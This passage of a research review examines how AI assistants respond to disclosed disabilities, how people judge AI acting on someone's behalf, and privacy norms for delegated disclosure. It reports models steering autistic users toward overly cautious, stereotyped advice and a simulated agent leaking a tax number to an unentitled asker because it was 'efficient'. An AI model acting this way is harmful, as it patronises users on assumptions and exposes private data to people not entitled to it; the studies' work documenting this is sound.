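- The user claims the stereotypical trait, such as having poor social skills.
- The user claims the opposite trait, such as having good social skills.

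Each model answered each version ten times. Twelve stereotypes, 120 variations, six models, four versions and ten runs come to about 345,000 responses.

The researchers measured the effect of disclosing autism by comparing how often a model recommended an option with the disclosure (*P*₁) and without it (*P*₀):

gap = |*P*₁ − *P*₀| ÷ the larger of *P*₁ and *P*₀

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, advised turning down social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when they didn't, a gap of (74.4 − 15.5) ÷ 74.4 = 0.79. Because the formula divides by the larger rate, a rise from 5% to 10% gives the same gap as a rise from 40% to 80%, so the underlying percentages are worth checking where the paper gives them.

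Disclosing autism changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Four stereotypes had an effect in at least five of the six models:

| Stereotype | Example of the choice | What disclosure made models recommend more | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Join coworkers for drinks or go home | Going home | 0.79 |
| Obsessive | Suggest a favorite movie or try a new one | The favorite | 0.73 |
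| Uninterested in romance | Go on a date or stay home | Staying home | 0.40 |
| Dangerous | Confront a stranger who bumped into you or let it go | Letting it go | 0.20 |

Averaged across the models, disclosure made advice to decline an invitation about 2.4 times as likely. It made almost no difference for the stereotypes about low intelligence, meanness and honesty.

If models give autistic users different advice, that doesn't show on its own that the advice is worse, since there would be no reason to disclose autism if it changed nothing. The versions with stated traits help distinguish a response to the user's needs from a stereotype. A model that suggests going home to a user who says they are introverted is responding to a trait the user stated, whereas a model that suggests it to a user who says only that they are autistic has filled in the introversion. Because the invitation, the tiredness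 and the two options are identical, the researchers can attribute the change in advice to the label.

The stated traits also served as a check on the dilemmas. If advice about the party had been the same for introverts and extroverts, a change after the word "autistic" would have had nothing to do with introversion. Stating the trait rather than its opposite changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations.

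Wohn and colleagues then tested whether the trait and autism mattered most in the same variations. On average the relationship was weak, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. It was strong in some cases, such as 0.60 for obsessiveness in Gemini 2.0 Flash, but weak for romance and danger. They conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the change, and that models may also give autistic users more cautious answers in general, or answers based on assumptions about what an autistic user wants to hear.

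The weak correlations don't rule out stereotyping, though. Suppose a model becomes 30 percentage points more likely to say "stay home" in every dilemma when the prompt describes the user as autistic. The correlation would be close to zero because the change would be the same size in every dilemma. But the model would clearly be stereotyping, because it would apply one belief to every autistic user in every situation.

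The experiment has several weaknesses. The models had to pick one of two options, whereas a chatbot would normally discuss both. Other models wrote the dilemmas, and real users rarely describe themselves in a single sentence. The six models tested, which also include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind current ones. No version combined the label with a trait, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user who wrote "I'm autistic and I love parties" would get good advice or whether the label would outweigh the statement, which an assistant's developers would need to know.

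### Eleven people and the same advice

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, aged 22 to 65, for 60 to 90 minutes each and showed them some of the results to find out whether they would welcome the more cautious advice. The participants disagreed sharply. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out and said such advice could do real damage, while another thought the advice made some sense in that situation. One participant appreciated the caution because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout." Another complained that the advice was "keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some participants liked the changes in one example but found them patronizing in the next.

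All 11 people had a formal diagnosis, so the label applies equally to each of them. Their disagreement would be expected if the label leaves most of a person's needs unspecified. Someone close to burnout may need permission to stay home, while someone lonely may need encouragement to go out. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, but even two people who disagree are enough to show that no single adjustment for autism will suit everyone.

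The models' explanations also changed how participants judged the advice. Several suspected condescension when they first saw a chart of how often models recommended each option, but became more sympathetic after reading a model's explanation that mentioned the user's comfort. The charts may have made the advice look worse than it was. Alternatively, the considerate explanation may have made it easier to accept the assumption that going out would make the user uncomfortable, which the user had never said.

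Most participants said they would still disclose their autism if they wanted advice about other people, and one planned to tell ChatGPT right after the interview. But several suggested describing relevant traits or needs, either instead of naming the diagnosis or in addition to it. One proposed telling the chatbot that the user is very logical and struggles in social situations, without mentioning autism. Another recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers, as the researchers did on a larger scale.

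Describing oneself can make a model too cautious, but Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that harmless personal context can also lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

### New headings, same advice

The models in that experiment changed what they recommended, but a model could also respond to a description by changing only how its answer looks. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, by Gupta and Buryi (2026), compares the two kinds of change in newer models, GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Neurodivergence" covers conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia.

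The models answered 24 questions for four imaginary users. In the first setup, they received no information about the user. In the second, they received a profile with the user's condition, traits and preferred style of communication. In the third, they received the profile and instructions to structure their answers, break tasks into small steps, acknowledge the user's experience and never advise the user to "seem normal."

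The last instruction concerns masking, which means hiding one's autistic or other neurodivergent traits in order to fit in. Psychologists have linked it to serious strain on mental health. Some of the questions invited such advice. In one, a user whose boss wants them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Two models rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer encouraged masking:

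| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Profile | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Profile and instructions | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The profile alone left the advice about masking almost unchanged, while the instructions reduced the scores by 44% and 36%. The profile did change the form of the answers. Words like "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to less than 0.5, and the answers had more headings. Answers produced with both the profile and the instructions had 2.2 more headings than the original answers and were 84 tokens longer.

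Gupta and Buryi describe the new headings and longer steps as a deep, structural change. A clearer layout can make an answer usable for a person with dyslexia or ADHD. But the better-organized answers still advised the person to act normal, and the profile did not change that.

The profiles may explain why. Besides naming a diagnosis, they listed the user's preferred format, level of detail and tone, and the models largely adapted what the profiles specified. The profiles included no preference about masking, so the models would have had to infer one from the diagnosis, and they didn't. The third condition mainly measured whether models obey an explicit ban. The study has no human raters, and another passage in the paper gives slightly lower scores for the third condition (0.29 and 0.40), so the exact reductions are uncertain.

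This result differs from the findings about parties and dates, where a bare label greatly changed the advice. That may be only because the models and questions were different, but both results are also consistent with a conventional view of autism as a problem to manage. A model that had learned this view would advise an autistic person to skip the party and to act normal at work. The label would make its advice more protective, but no more likely to question what counts as normal.

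### Convention as the default

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written by people who identified themselves as autistic. Many had found ChatGPT very useful for getting started on tasks, organizing their thoughts and calming down in a crisis. One person who felt overwhelmed at a public pool typed a few words, including "I'm autistic", and got help. The label served this person well, but the message also described the place and the feeling.

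The most common benefit the researchers identified was translation between autistic and conventional ways of communicating. One user wanted to tell a colleague bluntly that they had written three times in a week and received only vague promises. ChatGPT turned this into a polite message asking the colleague to take the lead on the problem. Other users pasted in messages they had received to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings.

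But one person came to rely on the same service so heavily that they couldn't send an email without it, and felt that algorithms were talking to people through them. They called this "the ultimate masking." Ma and colleagues argue that ChatGPT treats conventional professional manners as the correct way to write, so only the autistic person has to adapt. They suggest that a tool could also explain the user to others, for example by noting that a direct message is meant to be honest, not aggressive.

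Posts like these can't show how common each experience is. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's diagnosis, and people who write at length about ChatGPT are probably more fluent and more interested in technology than most. The posts do complicate the idea that encouraging masking is always harmful. The user with the unhelpful colleague wanted a polite email and got one. An assistant with a firm rule against helping people appear conventional might have lectured them about authenticity instead of helping. Such a rule replaces one belief about what autistic people need with another, though a kinder one.

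An assistant that followed convention by default would help the interviewee hide her need to eat. It might make her request for a break so polite that the panel missed it, or suggest that she wait until the end of the interview. She may want this if she thinks a break would lose her the job. The assistant can't tell whether she does from her diabetes or from the fact that most candidates don't ask for a break.

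### Three things the interviewee could say

Before the interview, she could tell her assistant "I am diabetic," "I need to eat every two hours" or "Do not mention my health." All three are short and personal, but they give the assistant very different things to work with:

| Statement | What the assistant could act on | What it would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| "I am diabetic" | A missed meal may be risky for her | Whether she takes insulin, how long she can wait and whom she has told |
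| "I need to eat every two hours" | The time by which she needs food | Whether she has a snack within reach and whether it may contact the panel |
| "Do not mention my health" | What to leave out of its messages | Whether she needs anything at all |

The first statement is a label. It might usefully prompt the assistant to keep track of time. It might also produce the kind of protective advice that autistic users received, such as to ask for a shorter interview or avoid jobs with long meetings, even though she may be capable of handling a full-length interview and long meetings.

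With the second statement, the assistant could see from her calendar that lunch was long ago and ask whether she wants a break. It doesn't need to know the reason, so it has less to leak. The same statement would work as well for someone who is pregnant or recovering from surgery. The statement is incomplete, because "every two hours" may be a rule for ordinary days that she is happy to stretch. But she can correct a rule she wrote herself more easily than an assumption she doesn't know the assistant is making.

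The third statement limits what the assistant may say, rather than describing her condition or her need. It applies even if a model predicts that the panel would be more sympathetic if they knew about her condition. It is also ambiguous, since she presumably doesn't mind if the assistant mentions her blood sugar in a private message to her. The second and third statements, together with permission to contact the panel, are enough for the assistant to make a good request: "Could we take ten minutes?"

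A developer could adapt the autism experiment to test whether an assistant treats a label as a need. The assistant would decide whether to suggest a break when the interviewee says nothing about her health or eating, when she says she is diabetic, when she says she needs to eat every two hours, and when she says she can easily go all day without food. If "I am diabetic" had as much effect as the stated need, the assistant would be assuming facts she never gave it. The developer should also add a condition missing from the original experiment, in which she says she is diabetic but can easily wait until the evening. If the assistant still suggested a break, it would be giving the label more weight than her own account of what she needs.

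Specific statements take more effort, and people can't anticipate everything an assistant might need to know. Wohn and colleagues list both "specific" and "unburdensome" among the qualities disclosure should have, and acknowledge that the two are in tension. Asking a question at the right time can reduce the burden. For example, "Do you need to eat during the interview?" takes a second to answer.

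The diagnosis still matters in an emergency. If she became confused and stopped answering, an assistant that knew only her eating schedule might conclude that she was busy. But "I am diabetic" doesn't tell the assistant what to do. "I take insulin, and if I seem confused I need sugar right away" gives the medical fact, the sign to look for and the help she needs. It would also stop the assistant from refusing to order her a soda.

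## Do norms change when an assistant acts for someone?

Even an assistant that knows exactly what the interviewee needs may have to ask the panel for it, and the panel would then receive the request from software rather than from her. Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank mostly record judgments of people acting for themselves, and neither dataset has a field for the person someone is acting for. A model trained on this data would therefore judge the assistant's request as if the interviewee had made it, which is a problem only if people judge the two requests differently.

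### Paying people to guess the common judgment

The most direct evidence comes from experiments about dividing money. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2008) introduced the method these experiments use. Respondents read about a situation and rate every available action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate." The experimenters pick one action at random and pay a bonus, originally $5, to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common rating. Respondents therefore do best by giving the rating they expect most others to give, even if their own opinion differs.

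The researchers score the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them. The average measures situated approval, but it depends on what people believe about one another. If everyone wrongly expected disapproval, as the landlords did when they guessed that others would turn away unmarried couples, the method would record that mistaken expectation as the norm.

Krupka and Weber asked people to rate how appropriate different choices were in the Dictator Game, in which one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In a second version, both players start with $5 and the dictator can give money or take it. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions. Yet people most often rated giving $2 in the first version "somewhat inappropriate" and taking $3 in the second "very inappropriate," although both choices leave the dictator with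 $8 and the other player with $2.

To predict behavior from these ratings, they assume that people weigh money against appropriateness. If an action *a* earns the player *π(a)* and has an average rating of *N(a)*, its value to the player is

*u(a)* = *V(π(a))* + *γN(a)*

where *V* is how much the player values the money and *γ* is how much she cares about acting appropriately. Keeping $9 scored 1.61 points below an equal split in the giving version and 1.80 points below it in the taking version. Suppose a player values each dollar at 1. Keeping $9 gains her $4 over an equal split, so she prefers the equal split if *γ* is above 4 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 2.5 in the giving version, or above 4 ÷ 1.80 ≈ 2.2 in the taking version. With a *γ* of 2.3, she would rather keep $9 in the first and share equally in the second. When other students played for real money, 18% split it equally in the giving version and 37%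 in the taking version, leaving out the few who gave away more than half.

A norm here is a rating for every option, so two situations can have the same best action and still differ in how people judge the other options. Something similar happens when an AI makes the decision.

### When an AI divides the money

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) report two experiments with a total of 2,658 people, in samples representative of the UK and the US. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for both.

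In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways for a dictator to divide £10 in whole pounds. Half rated a decision made by a person, and the other half rated one that the person had delegated to a large language model.

The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. The 1,505 US participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. In one group both players were people, in another an AI made the offer on a person's behalf, and in the third an AI decided on a person's behalf whether to reject it.

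The table shows how much the average rating changed when an AI replaced a person. An asterisk marks changes that were still reliable after the researchers corrected for testing 11 splits.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Making this split, when an AI is the dictator | Rejecting this offer, when an AI made it | Rejecting this offer, when an AI does the rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
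| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and AI. But they rated eight of the 11 splits lower when an AI made them. The largest drop, 0.21, is about a third of the distance between adjacent answers on the rating scale. The researchers also report Cliff's delta, the chance that a random rating of the AI is higher than a random rating of the person, minus the chance that it is lower. Delta was −0.16 for splits that favored the dictator and −0.05 for splits that favored the other player, so even the larger effect was small.

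Participants seem to have marked the AI down for making the decision at all, even when it made a fair one. This explanation fits the ratings at least as well as Niszczota and Antoniou's suggestion that people expect more equal offers from an AI. An equal split was rated 0.20 lower when an AI made it, twice the drop for giving nothing. In Krupka and Weber's formula, only the differences between options affect a choice, and the gap between sharing equally and giving nothing shrank slightly. Giving nothing may have had little room to fall, though, since people already rate it near the bottom of the scale.

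Rejecting an AI's offer was more acceptable overall, but only because of the generous offers. The researchers had predicted the strongest effect for low offers and found none there. They think people object to an AI giving away too much of its principal's money. That is plausible, but rejecting an offer of 8 leaves the principal worse off, because they also lose the remaining 2. Participants may instead have seen such an offer as a mistake that nobody has to honor.

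People did not reliably object to an AI rejecting offers on someone's behalf, so delegating to an assistant doesn't always lower approval.

Ratings of appropriateness may not predict how people respond to a real AI. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment in which players were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to reject high offers. Both results conflict with Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings.

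### What a model trained on human actors would get right

In the Dictator Game, a model that had learned only from judgments of people would correctly choose an equal split for an AI, and would probably rank most of the other splits correctly too. A test based on correlation would reveal little of its error, since a nearly uniform shift in the judgments hardly affects correlation.

A model that ignores who acts would overestimate how appropriate most of the AI's decisions look. A drop of 0.2 on a scale two points wide corresponds to roughly 0.9 on the 0-to-9 scale of the US survey of everyday behavior, where GPT-4.5's typical error was 0.68. The conversion is crude because the scales and questions differ, but ignoring who acts could cause an error as large as those researchers already measure. The model would also underestimate how acceptable it is to turn down an AI's generosity.

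If the pattern holds in interviews, the assistant could still use a norm model to determine that asking during a pause is better than interrupting an answer, but the model would overestimate how well people receive either request when software makes it. The assistant should also be careful about concessions. Offering to shorten the interview by ten minutes to make up for the break might please the panel, but it would give away the candidate's time.

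An interview differs from dividing £10, and a panel gives up little by granting a break. The ratings are from September and October 2025 and may also become outdated quickly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that US adults with prior AI experience already wanted very different amounts of automation in different parts of life. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that norms shift with the tools people use to make decisions.

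### Which flows of information are appropriate

The assistant also has to decide what to tell the panel, and money games offer little guidance on that. The theory of contextual integrity is more useful. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy even though anyone could have seen the people involved. Under this theory, sharing information violates privacy only if it breaks the norms of the setting.

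Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features. Here they are for two flows of the same fact:

| Feature | At the clinic | In the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The interviewee | The interviewee |
| Sender | The interviewee | Her assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | People deciding whether to hire her |
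| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Terms of transfer | In confidence | None agreed |

The last feature, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, covers conditions such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty to report. If a description omits any of the five features, people fill it in differently and may disagree only because they have imagined different information flows. For example, "Is it okay to mention her diabetes?" omits at least the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle.

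Unlike an acceptability prediction, the theory also offers a way to criticize norms. Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, then asks whose interests they serve, whether they respect ethical and political values, and whether they support the purpose of the setting. Employers might gain from knowing which applicants are healthiest, but patients who feared that employers would see their records might lie to their doctors or stay away, and healthcare would suffer. The practice could therefore fail the test even if most people came to accept it.

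Her consent matters here, but other conditions can also make an information flow appropriate. For example, Nissenbaum allows that doctors may sometimes report a contagious disease to health officials against a patient's wishes. An interview panel has no comparable claim to the candidate's diagnosis.

### Nine versions of one disclosure

The five features don't settle whether an assistant may send any information its principal could have sent. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, tested this with 169 people in the US. They chose 60 scenarios in which sharing the information would break a general privacy norm, such as telling a mutual friend about the new daily routine of someone who survived a partner's violence.

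For each scenario, a language model wrote nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. The vaguest message about the survivor was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one named her and disclosed where she jogs, which support organization she had visited, and that she had started therapy.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of six conditions, which varied whether the participant imagined being the sender, the subject or the recipient, and whether a person or the sender's AI assistant sent the message. Participants answered "yes" or "no" when asked if they would be comfortable with each of the nine messages in ten scenarios. This produced 1,650 sets of answers, which the researchers call personal privacy boundaries.

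Participants accepted some messages and refused others in 72% of these sets, refused all nine in 13%, and accepted all nine in 15%. One participant imagined a friend's AI agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. A general norm would forbid this disclosure, but the participant accepted the vague messages and rejected the detailed ones.

This shows that a single verdict on "sharing a friend's trauma" is too coarse for an assistant that has to choose actual words. It doesn't show that the general norms are wrong, because a message that says an unnamed friend has a healthier routine reveals almost nothing and so may not break the norm.

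#### Role, delegation and the need for privacy

None of the three factors changed overall acceptance reliably. Each affected how strongly people reacted to particular features of a message.

When senders shared facts about themselves, extra detail put recipients off about a third as much as it did senders (log-odds slopes of −0.25 and −0.72). When the message was about someone else, recipients minded identifying information less than senders did, while the people it was about reacted much as senders did.

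People who wrote about themselves didn't reliably mind including their names, but they did when an AI assistant sent the message. Their acceptance of named messages fell by about 24 percentage points at the two lower levels of detail. Recipients were also less comfortable with named messages from an AI, by 28 to 30 points when the message was about the sender and 13 to 15 points when it was about someone else. They were more accepting of detailed messages about unnamed third parties when an AI sent them. The AI made no reliable difference to how people reacted to detail in general.

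Participants who scored one standard deviation above average on a questionnaire measuring need for privacy accepted 15% of messages about other people that named the person, compared with 25% for participants who scored one standard deviation below average. When the messages were anonymous, the two groups accepted 72% and 71%, respectively.

The effect of delegation may come from people reacting to a message that goes out before they have seen it, rather than from AI itself. The question in the AI conditions asked about an assistant that "automatically shared" the information, while the human version left out "automatically". An experiment in which the sender approves the AI's draft could separate the two explanations, and it would be closer to how the interviewee might use her assistant.

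The results on role seem to conflict with an earlier finding. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, used the Krupka-Weber method with dictators, recipients and uninvolved people, and all three groups reported the same norms. But their respondents were guessing a common judgment, while Guo and colleagues asked people what they would be comfortable with themselves. People can agree on what is generally appropriate and still want different things depending on their role. Role may also affect norms about money and norms about secrets differently.

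Two people given the same scenario, role and delegation condition agreed on 59% of the messages on average, compared with about half for random yes-or-no answers. One person's answers in two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that models predict individual privacy judgments poorly from general profiles. It also makes the interviewee's willingness to tell a colleague about her diabetes weak evidence about the panel. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset for aligning AI with people's privacy preferences, likewise words its questions separately for human and AI senders.

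### How model agents respond to a request

A panelist may also ask questions, and an assistant whose first message was discreet could reveal the rest in its replies. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated such conversations between two language models, one playing a person with a private fact and the other trying to obtain it. The researchers varied whether the current activity required the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it.

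The main experiments covered home addresses, bank account numbers and national identity numbers. The table uses an online marketplace to illustrate the four situations. The last three columns show the number of conversations, out of 27, in which the holder revealed the information, depending on whether its simulated memories described a trusting person, a skeptical person or neither.

| Who asks for a buyer's home address | Neither | Trusting | Skeptical |
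|---|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, in a chat about laptops | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| A courier company's employee, in the same chat | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| A marketing employee, after a purchase that needs delivery | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| The delivery team, after the same purchase | 27 | 27 | 22 |

Without an added disposition, the model handled the clear cases well but failed when the need was real and the wrong person asked. A skeptical disposition helped only a little in those cases, and it led the model to refuse five of the 27 requests from people entitled to the information.

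The results also depended on how the model reasoned. In the results above, it considered what someone like its character would do in the situation. When it instead compared options by how well they served its goal, it disclosed the information in 15 of 27 courier-type conversations, up from 2. In one, the model played a farmer and gave an irrigation consultant the farmer's tax number for a supposed grant application because that was "the most efficient path forward." An assistant focused mainly on completing its task could reason its way to the same mistake.

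These numbers are rough because each cell covers only nine scenarios with three runs each, and the scenarios differ in more ways than the two that define the rows. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Three other models, none of them current, also shared the secret with the wrong person in 12 to 18 of 27 conversations when the need was real. All four models played people guarding their own secrets, so the results only suggest how an assistant would guard someone else's.

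The interviewee could easily face the same problem. Her prospective employer may have an office that arranges accommodations and sometimes needs medical details. If a panelist says, "We need to know the condition before we can approve a break," this sounds official, but the panelist may be no more entitled to the answer than the marketing employee was to the address. The assistant would do better to check who is asking, for what purpose, and whether she has approved that recipient than to be suspicious of everyone. General suspicion might lead it to withhold details she had agreed to share with the accommodations office.

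### How much to tell the panel

The panel knows whose interview it is, so the assistant can't protect her by leaving out her name, which is what people cared about most when an AI did the sharing. It can only control the detail:

| Message to the panel | What it reveals about her health |
|---|---|
| "Could we take a ten-minute break?" | Nothing |
| "She needs ten minutes to eat." | Possibly nothing |
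| "She needs to eat for a medical reason." | That she has some condition |
| "She has diabetes and missed lunch." | Her diagnosis |

The first message is probably enough. If the panel hesitates, the second gives a reason anyone can understand. The last two need her explicit permission.

Some disabled people already work this way. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the US about what they tell AI assistants. Participants usually described what they needed for a task and left out the diagnosis. One had told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair but had never named the underlying condition, either to ChatGPT or to an employer of more than five years. Another preferred to name a condition along with the need, because the disability was invisible and the request made little sense without it. The interviewee's diabetes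 is also invisible, so they may have the same reason to say more. The sample is too small to show which approach is more common, but the interviews do show that the shortest message isn't right for everyone.

The interviews also show that an assistant can reveal a fact without anyone asking for it. One participant had set up separate personas in an assistant, including one for nutrition, and still got dietary objections when looking for somewhere to have dinner with a friend. Another participant's assistant kept recommending the same wheelchair taxi company in unrelated answers. Similarly, if the interviewee once mentioned insulin while ordering groceries, her assistant might mention it unprompted in a message to the panel. Taheri and colleagues found that participants wanted control over where such facts could be used, but four of the eight who discussed setting this for each message rejected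 the idea.

She could approve the wording of the message before the call. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 US adults, participants often wanted an AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say. Approving the message in advance would give her the final say, and it would remove the automatic sharing that may have troubled people in the privacy experiment.

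The assistant might not need to contact the panel. If people judge a request less favorably because software makes it, the assistant could privately remind her to make the request herself, as long as she is well enough. The request would then come from a person, as in the norm datasets, and she would choose how much to explain.
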